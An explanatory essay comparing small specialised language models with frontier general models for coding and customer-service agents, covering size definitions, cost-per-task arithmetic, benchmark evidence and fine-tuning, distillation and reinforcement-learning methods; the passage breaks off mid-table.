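# Small specialised models versus frontier general models for coding and customer service

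## What counts as small, specialised and a replacement

Companies use language models, which are programs that continue text, to write software and answer customers. They usually rent access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available at the time, and pay for the amount of text it reads and writes. It may be cheaper to train a smaller model further for the one job and run that instead. Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that such models are good enough for most of the work of software agents. If they are right, much of the present demand for frontier models, and for the data centres that run them, comes from habit.

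Plenty of evidence exists, but it is hard to compare, largely because people use the words "small", "specialised" and "replace" loosely. A model called "small" in a headline may have 9 billion parameters or several hundred billion, and the claim that it beat a frontier model may rest on a higher average score in a single run of one test.

### Size and running cost

The usual measure of a model's size is its parameter count, the number of values that training adjusts. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Bigger models need more computation for each token, so the cost of inference (running a trained model) rises with both model size and the amount of text. Providers charge by the million tokens, and more for output than for input. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists OpenAI's July 2026 rates as $5 for input and $30 for output with GPT-5.5,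 its April 2026 flagship, and $1 and $6 with GPT-5.6 Luna, its budget model. A low price does not prove that a model is small, and makers of proprietary models rarely publish the parameter counts that would confirm it.

Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers quickly enough for one person. They avoid a fixed size limit because devices improve, but for 2025 they drew the line at about 10 billion parameters. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), which compares small and frontier models on command-line tasks, uses the same figure. Mid-sized models, with roughly 10 to 150 billion parameters, are too big for most consumer devices but far smaller than the largest models. Many of the successes that people credit to small models came from mid-sized ones. "Frontier" describes a model's rank in capability and implies no particular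 size.

Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, run and train further. Most specialised models are built from these open-weight models, which can be large. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Kimi K3 is also a mixture of experts. This type of model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them at a time, called its active parameters. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) explains that the amount of computation depends on the active parameters, but the memory needed depends on the total, because the next token may go to any expert and so all of them must be loaded. The active count can therefore mislead a buyer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026)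 compares a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, with an ordinary model that has 4 billion. The two scored nearly the same on a set of school mathematics problems, but the first used roughly 70 gigabytes of memory, compared with 17 for the second, and produced 4,618 tokens a second, compared with 12,767.

### An agent handling a refund

An agent is a model run in a loop, in which it calls outside software, reads the result and decides what to do next. Suppose a customer tells a food-delivery company that a dish was missing from an order. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the company's instructions and refund policy, a description of each available tool, and the customer's message into the model's input. The model first outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. In this case, the function is an order lookup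 and the argument is the order number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own", so the harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the input.

The model then checks the policy, which in this example allows a refund for a missing item within 24 hours, once the customer has confirmed which item it was. It compares the delivery time in the order record with that limit and asks the customer which item was missing. After the customer answers, the model writes a second tool call to refund the right amount on the right order. The harness carries out the call, and the model writes a closing message.

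That makes four runs of the model, and the input to each includes everything that came before. If the runs average 6,000 tokens of input and 150 of output, handling the refund costs about 14 cents at GPT-5.5's rates and under 3 cents at Luna's, before any discount for repeated input. Real inputs can be far longer. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) studied a home-automation system with five call sites, which are fixed places in the software where a model does one kind of task. At one site, the input listed every device in the building and averaged 28,122 tokens. That site accounted for 81% of the spending when a hosted model did all the work, though another site had more need of a capable model.

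Coding agents work in the same loop with different tools: they open files, edit them and run tests.

A service agent does good or harm through its tool calls, which can go wrong in several ways. The model must pick the right tool and fill in its arguments. It must also recognise when no tool applies, which *AuditKIT* (2026) tests separately. Even a valid call may be a mistake. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that act on the wrong record, change a record before getting the required confirmation, or send an acceptable message without changing the database. For this reason *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of service agents, scores the final state of the database. It gives the agent a database, tools and a written policy, simulates a customer making a request, then checks whether the database matches the one outcome the policy permits.

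### Separating size from training

A specialised model is a model of any size that has had further training for one kind of work. Separating the effects of specialised training and size requires four models: a small general model, the same small model after specialised training, a large model with specialised training, and a frontier general model. Comparing the first two shows the effect of training. Comparing the two specialised models shows the effect of size, provided they were trained alike. Composer, the coding model from the code-editor company Cursor, is one commercial example of a large specialised model.

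Most announcements compare only the small specialised model with the frontier one. The two differ in both size and training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from each. An experiment at Dialpad, a business-communications company, shows how much such a comparison can hide. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) gave the same training to six versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and measured the share of test requests for which each produced exactly the expected tool calls. The results for the smallest and largest versions on two of the datasets are below.

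| Model | xLAM, before training | xLAM, after | ToolACE, before training | ToolACE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 66.0% | 85.6% | 19.9% | 26.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 78.3% | 88.7% | 28.5% | 32.9% |

The trained small model beats the untrained larger one on xLAM but not on ToolACE, so neither result alone supports a general conclusion. On xLAM, the small model started 12.3 points behind and gained 19.6 from training, which put it 7.3 ahead. On ToolACE, it started 8.6 points behind and gained only 6.1, so it stayed behind. Size still matters, because when both models get the same training, the larger one leads by 3.1 points on xLAM and 6.9 on ToolACE.

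The Dialpad study has no frontier model, and its largest model is only mid-sized. Li and colleagues tested both smaller and frontier models on 507 simulated tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, completed 5.65% of attempts before specialised training and 13.33% after it. The mid-sized Qwen3.8-27B went from 51.70% to 60.78%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a frontier model, reached 66.50%. Training more than doubled the small model's score, but it still failed too often to do the job. These results don't isolate the effect of size, because the two Qwen models come from different releases and the researchers trained all the parameters of the larger one but only a light add-on for the smaller.

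A general model may also have been trained for specific tasks. Kaliaperumal notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 for terminal work and for tasks that several agents share. A frontier model leads partly because of its size and partly because of extensive training on these same tasks.

Model size may also matter most on tasks that the training data don't cover. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) examines models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments, a very different task from customer service. Specialised training nearly erased the advantage of larger models on the kinds of experiment it covered, but larger models kept most of their advantage on new kinds. If customer service is similar, small models will be weakest on kinds of request that their training didn't cover.

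### Four meanings of "replace"

Few companies say in advance what would count as replacing a frontier model. The food-delivery company Meituan did. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe how its engineers trained a 31-billion-parameter model to take over from GPT-5.4 in customer service. They write c for an operating context (a policy, a set of tools and a prompt) and require, in every context:

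- Q(new, c) ≥ Q(old, c) − δ
- H(new, c) ≤ H(old, c)
- K(new) < K(old)

Q is the quality of service, and δ is the loss of quality the company will tolerate. H is the rate of hard violations, such as a prohibited refund, and K is the average cost of serving an interaction. The definition is strict because good results in one context cannot offset bad ones in another. Most claims of replacement are looser and have one of four meanings.

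The loosest standard for a replacement is an equal average score on a test. An average can hide differences between models. On Meituan's own combined score, the new model got 96.07 and GPT-5.4 got 96.10, but the new model completed fewer simulated cases correctly (94.1% against 96.8%), and reviewers confirmed faults in fewer of its conversations (1.97% against 4.60%). Whether these differences balance out depends on what the faults were. A finding of "no significant difference" is even weaker evidence that one model can replace another. In a test of device control by Kasnesis and colleagues, a local model got 110 of 116 cases right, and the hosted Claude Sonnet 5 got the same 110 right plus five more. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but with so few cases, that is a poor reason to call the models equal.

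Equal reliability on every case is a much harder standard. Researchers measure part of it with two numbers. If a model completes a given task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all of them succeed, pass^k, is p^k. Both are then averaged over the tasks. An agent that always completes half its tasks and never completes the rest averages 50%, as does an agent with a 50% chance of completing each task. But pass^20 is 50% for the first and about one in a million for the second. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B without extra training trailed Claude Opus 5 by 15 points on average, but it succeeded on all 20 attempts at only 10.93% of tasks, against 47.53% for Opus. Qwen succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89.35% of tasks, but that doesn't help a customer whose attempt fails.

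Consistency is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds three more, borrowed from fields such as aviation: whether an agent copes with timeouts and rewordings, whether its stated confidence tracks its success, and how bad its failures are. Models with similar average scores can differ in how bad their failures are. Two small models in the home-automation study scored 56.0% and 50.9% at controlling devices, but the first acted on 87.2% of requests for devices that the building did not have, while the second did nothing on 72.7% of requests that it should have carried out. If they handled refunds, the first would issue refunds that were not owed and the second would leave valid requests unprocessed.

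Finance departments care about replacement in the sense of a lower cost per completed task, which token price alone does not determine. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average. If every failure also goes to a human agent at a cost of h, the average cost of a case is c + (1 − p)h. Suppose a small model costs 2 cents per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time, a frontier model costs 14 cents and succeeds 95% of the time, and a human agent costs $3 per case. The small model costs about 3 cents per success and the frontier model about 15 cents, but with the human agent's cost included, the average case costs 92 cents with the small model and 29 cents with the frontier model.

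Retries fix only some failures, and they can raise the cost of each completed task. Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, replayed the runs of one coding agent and found that allowing four attempts instead of one raised completion from 59.7% to 70.0%, while the cost per completed task rose from about $0.70 to $1.32, or nearly $5 for each extra completed task. Failed runs can also use more tokens than successful ones. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run on a software task used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. Specialised training can reduce token use even when it does not raise the score. *String* (2026) reports a 27-billion-parameter model that solved 17 of 20 tasks both before and after training, but generated at most half as many tokens per task afterwards.

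The last meaning is less total use of frontier models, and a company can achieve the other three without reducing that total. At Meituan, an outside frontier model still inspects the new model's conversations around the clock, diagnoses its errors and drafts the corrections it learns from. Growth in the number of calls can also offset the reduction. If 70% of an agent's calls move to a small model and cheaper service then quadruples the total number of calls, the frontier model handles 20% more calls than it did at the start.

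### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical arguments can show why narrow work should need a smaller model, but not how small. Controlled training experiments can separate the effect of size from the effect of training, but they usually score one tool call at a time, and a better call does not guarantee a better outcome. In *FinTrace* (2026), a test on financial questions, training on worked examples raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score for choosing tools from 0.33 to 0.60, while the average mark for its final answers fell slightly, from 2.00 to 1.93. Tests with simulated customers check whole conversations against a known correct result, but their results apply to real customers only as far as the simulation resembles them. Coding benchmarks also check the end result, by running tests on the finished program.

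Experiments that swap the model at one call site show which parts of an agent need a frontier model. Companies' accounts of their own products show what they found worth building, but the companies choose which figures to publish. Live comparisons, which split real traffic between two models, come closest to what customers experience, but few customers leave ratings. In Meituan's latest period, the new model led GPT-5.4 by 1.73 points of satisfaction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Spending and usage records are the only direct evidence of total demand for frontier models, but they don't show whether a smaller model would have done the same work.

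## The theoretical case for small models, and the replies

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* is a position paper that relies on other people's results and reports no experiments of its own. Belcak and colleagues argue that agents should use small models by default and call a large one only when a step needs it. They claim that small models are capable enough for most of the calls an agent makes, that these calls use only a narrow range of a large model's abilities, and that small models cost far less to run.

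### Capability, narrowness and price

Their evidence for capability is a list of small models that matched much larger ones on benchmarks. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models at common-sense reasoning and coding while running about 15 times faster. Salesforce trained xLAM-2-8B for tool calls, and it beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at them. Other examples on the list are weaker evidence. RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, performed about as well as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at predicting text, but GPT-3 dates from 2020 and RETRO could look things up in a large database. SmolLM2 matched 70-billion-parameter models that were two years older. Small models are clearly improving fast, but a company choosing one today has to compare it with today's large models, which have improved too.

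Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, tested the capability claim on four tasks that agents do constantly: approving commands to a computer, finding relevant parts of an old conversation, deciding whether to save a fact, and choosing a tool. The pass mark for each task was the score of a low-compute method that uses no language model, such as keyword search. Four versions of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, failed every task. In choosing the right tool, simple word matching scored 91.3% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model approved 98.8% of the commands it should have referred to someone else.

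The result doesn't refute Belcak and colleagues, because they mostly have fine-tuned models in mind and these models had no training for the chores. Hu and Ramachandran also didn't test a large model, which might have failed too. They do show that some narrow calls don't need a language model. The best use they found for a small model was reordering 20 candidate passages picked by keyword search. A 4-billion-parameter model used this way raised the share of relevant passages in the top five from 44.0% to 48.6%.

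The case for narrow models rests on how agents use them. Prompts confine a model to a few routines, and the surrounding code can read its output in only one format. A general model can produce many formats and occasionally uses the wrong one, so Belcak and colleagues expect a small model trained on a single format to be more dependable. Nvidia's blog post *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI*, which also promotes the company's own small models and training software, goes further and claims that such a model won't drift because "it isn't aware of any other output formats". That is wrong for a fine-tuned model, which was trained on many other formats before it was fine-tuned.

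A task with a narrow output format can also require a decision that draws on many kinds of information. In the food-delivery example, a small model can learn to write the refund call reliably, but whether to send it depends on the policy, the order record and what the customer has said.

Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion, counting delay, energy and computation. The larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters, so the estimate mostly reflects the difference in size. Nvidia later gave the same range for a small Llama model against one with 405 billion parameters, which is at least 50 times as large, so the range is best read as a rule of thumb. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a processor for running language models, still cites the estimate in its case for small models trained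 for single jobs.

A buyer may save less than a comparison with frontier models suggests, because the alternative to a specialised small model is often a cheap general one. OpenAI, for example, charges a fifth as much for its budget model as for its flagship.

### The estimate that 40 to 70% of calls could move

The paper's best-known numbers come from an appendix on three open-source agent frameworks. Belcak and colleagues estimate that specialised small models could reliably handle about 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They list each framework's uses for a model, sort them into routine and demanding, and state a percentage. In MetaGPT, for example, they count template documents and boilerplate code as routine, and architectural reasoning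 and debugging as demanding.

They give no call logs and did not run a small model in any of the frameworks, so the percentages are judgements. To get a share of calls from a list of uses, someone has to count how often each use occurs. The highest figure, for Cradle, is the least reliable, because Cradle works from screenshots and they say earlier in the paper that they do not explicitly consider models that process images.

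Even an accurate share of calls that could move to a small model would not determine the effect on spending or reliability. Suppose 60% of an agent's calls are routine and average 1,000 tokens, while the rest average 10,000. Moving every routine call would then move only 13% of the tokens. Now suppose the agent makes ten calls per task, six of them move, and each moved call adds a 2% chance of a mistake that makes the task fail. About 11% of the tasks that used to succeed would then fail.

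The paper describes a procedure that could have tested the estimates, but doesn't apply it to the three frameworks. The procedure has four steps: logging an agent's calls, grouping them by task, fine-tuning a small model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and repeating the process as new data arrive. Kasnesis and colleagues later tried the underlying idea on their home-automation system. Keeping a hosted model for only two of the five call sites nearly matched using it for all five, at 28% of the cost.

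### Objections in the paper and in the post

The most familiar objection that Belcak and colleagues address is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task, because performance rises predictably with size. A related hypothesis is that large models have a "semantic hub", an internal representation that carries knowledge across languages and subjects, and that small models have no room for one. Belcak and colleagues reply that studies of size hold a model's design constant, whereas small models benefit from designs of their own, and that these studies leave out fine-tuning. They add that extra reasoning costs less with a small model, and that agents break work into steps too simple to need much general understanding.

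Some of these replies are weaker than they look. A company can fine-tune a large model too, and in the Dialpad experiment the largest model stayed ahead of the smallest after both had the same training. Longer reasoning uses more tokens, which reduces the saving. The argument about breaking work into simple steps holds if engineers have already done that in code, but if the agent does it as it goes along, the company still needs a model good enough to plan. The replies do support the more modest claim that a small model can be good enough for a given step without being the best.

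Another objection is that large shared services are cheaper to run. A provider can keep its machines busy with requests from many customers, while a company with its own specialised model pays for hardware that often sits idle and for staff to maintain it. The authors think better scheduling software and falling set-up costs will help, but they concede that "the jury is still out". They also accept that habit alone could keep large models dominant. By their figures, investors put $57 billion into cloud infrastructure for AI in 2024, when the market for access to large models was worth $5.6 billion.

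The authors invited critiques and promised to publish them. By January 2026 the correspondence page that Nvidia hosts had one letter, from Alexei Novikov, and a note about a backlog. Novikov liked the paper but pointed out that some practitioners see reasoning models as a replacement for engineered workflows. Belcak answered that small models can reason too. That only partly answers him, because if one model plans and carries out a whole task, there may be few fixed, narrow calls left to give to a small model. Novikov also noted that many banks can't send confidential data to an outside provider. This is a good reason to run a model in-house, but an open-weight model of any size would meet that need.

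### Specialisation with limited resources

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation of why a specialised model should be better at its job. The paper, co-written by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argues against artificial general intelligence as a goal for the field and includes no experiments on small models.

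Goldfeder and colleagues start from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under the theorem, no single learning or optimisation method works best on every problem. Goldfeder and colleagues recast this in terms of resources, arguing that a system that spends a fixed amount of energy learning a few tasks should beat one that spreads the same energy over very many. Tasks can also interfere with each other when they compete for the same parameters, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues see mixture-of-experts models as a concession to specialisation, since such a model gets its breadth from specialised parts. Their example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

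One objection is Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that methods which use more computation tend to beat methods which build in human expertise. The authors agree with Sutton. They say that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still gain from working only on proteins.

The resource argument depends on equal budgets, but budgets in this market are very unequal. If a frontier developer spends 1,000 times as much as a company training a specialist, and spreads it evenly over 100 kinds of work, each kind gets ten times the specialist's budget. The authors also acknowledge that tasks with a common structure can help each other rather than interfere. Answering a customer, following a policy and writing code have a good deal in common.

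*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a general model predicts text across all its tasks as well as possible, it matches every specialist on that specialist's own task. This limits the case for small models, because a specialist can do better only where the general model falls short of this ideal. All real models fall short, so the theorem doesn't determine which kind of model performs better in practice.

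A comparison in mathematics separates the influences fairly well. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) reports how many of 488 problems each model proved within 32 attempts. The models wrote their proofs in a language a computer can check.

| Model | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| General (Qwen3) | 6.8% | 12.7% |
| Specialised (Goedel) | 42.0% | 48.6% |

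Specialised training added about 35 points at either model size, while quadrupling the size added only about 6. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model, proved 74.8%. A company that looked only at the table would choose the small specialist, which would be the right choice only if the general model cost too much.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

The usual argument against specialised models is that they stay the same while general models improve, until a new general model overtakes them. The standard example is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial-data company Bloomberg trained from scratch. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) described how they assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text, and argued that general models could not replace models made for one field. BloombergGPT beat open general models of similar or greater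 size on financial tests by wide margins.

OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. That summer, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two with each other and with models trained for each individual test. The last row below gives accuracy, and the others give F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false answers.

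| Test | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment of news and microblogs | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting of headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in loan agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Questions about company reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT in four of the five comparisons. Li, Chan and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's own paper, which used a different set of labels for headlines, so the small gap on headlines means little. The gap on questions about company reports is too large for such a difference to explain.

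The last column, which people who cite this episode against specialisation tend to leave out, covers models trained for a single test. These models are tiny by current standards. They clearly beat GPT-4 at sorting headlines and finding names, roughly tied with it on sentiment, and lost badly on questions that took several steps of arithmetic. A model for one call site has a much narrower job than BloombergGPT, which specialised in an industry but still had to do many kinds of work. However, the narrow models were sensitive to their training data. The winner at finding names scored 82.7 after training on similar financial agreements and 17.2 after training on general text.

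Bloomberg never used BloombergGPT commercially. Wayne Barlow, who runs its terminal products, told the trade publication A-Team Insight in April 2026 that the company had built the model for research and that none of its products runs on it (*Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap*). He didn't say that GPT-4 was the reason. The products combine commercial models, open-weight models and smaller ones that Bloomberg builds itself, some of them chosen for speed. This mixture is close to what Belcak and colleagues recommend.

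More recent evidence suggests that general models differ mainly in overall strength. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) tried to predict which queries each model would get right. A single capability score per model did nearly as well (prediction error 0.27) as a description that also allowed for eight kinds of specialisation (0.24). Choosing between general models by their specialities therefore gains little when they differ widely in price and overall strength. This may not apply to models with extra training for one job.

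### Cost per task

Whether a small specialist pays off depends on what its mistakes cost. The earlier formula for the average cost of a case covers the attempt and the human agent who steps in after a failure, but not the fixed cost of training and maintaining a specialised model. Write a for the cost of an attempt, p for the success rate and f for the cost of a failure of any kind. Spreading the fixed cost, F, over N tasks then gives the cost per task:

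C = a + (1 − p)f + F/N

For example, a small model might cost $0.04 per attempt and succeed 70% of the time, while a frontier model costs $0.20 and succeeds 73% of the time. If each failure costs $5, and leaving aside the fixed cost for now, the small model costs 0.04 + 0.30 × 5 = $1.54 per task and the frontier model costs 0.20 + 0.27 × 5 = $1.55. The frontier model is five times as expensive per attempt but only one cent more expensive per task.

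The small model is cheaper when f is below $5.33 (0.16 ÷ 0.03), and the frontier model is cheaper when f is above that. The last column of the table below shows how many tasks the small model must handle to recover a fixed cost of $10,000.

| Cost of a failure | Small model | Frontier model | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.34 | $0.47 | about 77,000 |
| $5 | $1.54 | $1.55 | 1,000,000 |
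| $20 | $6.04 | $5.60 | never recovers it |

Near the break-even point, the choice depends on a difference of three percentage points in success rate, which is hard to measure. A standard statistical test would need about 3,500 test cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The formula also assumes that a failure costs the same with either model. If the small model's failures cost $5.50 on average and the frontier model's still cost $5, the small model's total cost rises to $1.69, which is more than the frontier model's.

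*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses only the cost per success, a/p. In the example, this is about 6 cents for the small model and 27 cents for the frontier model, so the small model is clearly better by this measure. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object that the measure assumes retrying will fix every failure, when a model that gets a question wrong may keep getting it wrong.

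Their own formula adds the price of an error to the cost of an attempt, as above, and also includes a charge for delay. As an example, they estimate the price of a wrong diagnosis at $333 by multiplying the average medical malpractice payout by the chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to one. That estimate leaves out the harm to the patient. They conclude that companies automating serious work should usually buy the most powerful model available, because errors cost far more than tokens.

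In the narrower experiment behind that advice, Zellinger and Thomson compared models that reason at length with models that don't, on difficult mathematics questions. The reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than a threshold, which the paper gives as 1 cent in one place and 20 cents in another. The threshold was so low because the reasoning models made far fewer errors. None of the models was a small specialist, and a specialist that nearly matches the frontier model raises the threshold, as the $5.33 in the example shows.

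Fixed costs vary even more than the cost of failure. Two 2023 papers on FinGPT, an open-source financial model, give different figures for how much computing BloombergGPT took, but similar estimates of its cost, $2.67 million and about $3 million. The second paper puts the cost of adapting an existing open model at under $300 per training run. If each failure costs $1, the small model in the example recovers a fixed cost of $300 after about 2,300 tasks, and $3 million after about 23 million. Neither fixed cost includes the staff who collect examples, check results and retrain the model when a policy changes. A company also pays for each specialised model separately. *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) similarly notes that the cost of training vision models for particular places grows with the number of places, and that using smaller models offsets only part of the increase. General models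 also keep getting cheaper, which can eliminate the saving before the company has recovered its costs.

Idle hardware raises a, the cost per attempt. If a machine costs $4 an hour and can handle 100 tasks an hour, an attempt costs $0.04 only when the machine is always busy. At 80% use it costs $0.05, which cancels the small model's one-cent lead when failures cost $5. Customer-service traffic has peaks, and a company that buys enough capacity for 100 tasks in the busiest hour may average 30 an hour. Each attempt then costs about $0.13, and the small model's total cost, including failures, is $1.63 per task against $1.55 for the frontier model. If failures cost only $1, the small model is still cheaper, at $0.43 against $0.47. Kasnesis and colleagues count calls to their local models as free, which is fair only for someone who already owns the machine and has no other use for it.

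## How a model is trained for one job

Bloomberg trained its financial model from scratch, but most companies that want a specialised model start from an open-weight one that can already hold a conversation. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples. They may then use reinforcement learning or distillation from another model. Any of these methods can change all the model's parameters or train only a small add-on.

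### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning needs conversations in which a person or another model did the job correctly. At each position in a conversation, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and training adjusts the parameters to make the example's token more probable. If x is the text that the harness supplied and y is the correct output, training minimises this quantity, called the loss:

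L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to token yₜ given everything before it. A token to which the model already assigned a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one at 1% adds about 4.6, so training mostly changes the predictions the model would have got wrong.

The sum includes only the tokens the model has to write. In the refund example, these are the two tool calls, the question to the customer and the closing message, or about 600 tokens in a conversation of more than 6,000. The instructions, the customer's messages and the order record stay in the example as context but add nothing to the loss, because the harness supplies them in real use. If they counted, the model would be trained mostly to predict text it never has to write, and it might learn to invent an order record instead of waiting for the lookup.

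The trained model does well in situations that resemble its training examples. According to *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, an early mistake that the examples never contain puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another. The problem grows with the length of the task, so it matters more for an agent than for a model that answers one question.

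### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter and usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. A model keeps most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices and γ is a fixed scaling constant. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million values. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 values, less than 1% as many. B starts out as all zeros, which means that the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

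LoRA makes training cheaper, but the model stays the same size and costs about as much to run. LoRA can reduce the cost of idle hardware, because one server can hold a single copy of the original model and many sets of B and A, called adapters. A company could then handle refunds and booking changes on the same machine, with a different adapter for each.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on several Llama and Qwen models. The two learned equally well from small and medium-sized datasets, but LoRA fell behind when there was more to learn than the adapter could hold. It also did worse when the researchers followed the 2021 paper's recommendation and attached it only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was about ten times higher for LoRA, so an experiment that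 uses the same rate for both methods can put one of them at a disadvantage.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. This works even with a proprietary teacher, since it requires only the finished text.

By 2023, developers had made open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna in this way and reported that they came close to proprietary ones. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) found that such a model could match the style and confidence of the model it was trained to imitate while still being less factually accurate and worse at solving problems. They were criticising attempts to copy a whole model, which they distinguished from copying it on one task. A company that trains a refund model is copying only one task, which is easier.

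Small models have since become much better at problems with checkable answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, after training on 800,000 examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, describes a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 94.3 on the 2026 competition after training with a mixture of methods. The same model scored 70.2 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where several larger models passed 80. It had no training in tool calls. The 2023 criticism now applies more to broad knowledge than to narrow skills that a program can check.

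Copying finished answers still leaves the student unprepared for its own mistakes. On-policy distillation, which Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, applied to language models, has the student write an attempt and the teacher score every token of it. One common score is

rₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ) − log π_student(yₜ)

where both models have read the same conversation up to that point. Suppose the student starts a refund call before the customer has said which dish was missing. If the student gave that token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 1%, the score is −4.1, and training makes the premature call much less likely. If the teacher gives it 90%, the score is +0.4. The correction comes at the point of the mistake, in a situation that the student actually got itself into.

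The Qwen developers compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting from a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines Lab then used on-policy distillation to raise a similar model from 60% to 70%, and estimated that this took a ninth to a thirtieth of the computation that more copying would have needed. That estimate is less certain, because the lab extrapolated the computation for copying and did not run it.

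The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. A company can get them by running an open-weight teacher, but proprietary services usually don't provide them, so it can often get only finished answers from the strongest models.

A model can also teach itself if one copy gets extra information, such as the solution, and scores the attempts of a second copy that doesn't have it. Cursor trains Composer 2.5 partly this way, using hints as the extra information. But when Kaur, Ri and colleagues (*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, 2026) tried the method on five models that reason at length, accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17% of its original value.

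### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score attempts, but no worked answers. The model tries each task several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the widely used version called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Earlier methods trained a second model to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO saves that expense by comparing each attempt with the others in its group:

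advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with limits on how much the model can change.

The table shows four attempts at the refund. One scorer checks only whether the right refund is in the database at the end, and the other also checks that the customer confirmed the missing dish.

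| Attempt | Reward, database only | Advantage | Reward, with confirmation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which dish was missing, then refunds it | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
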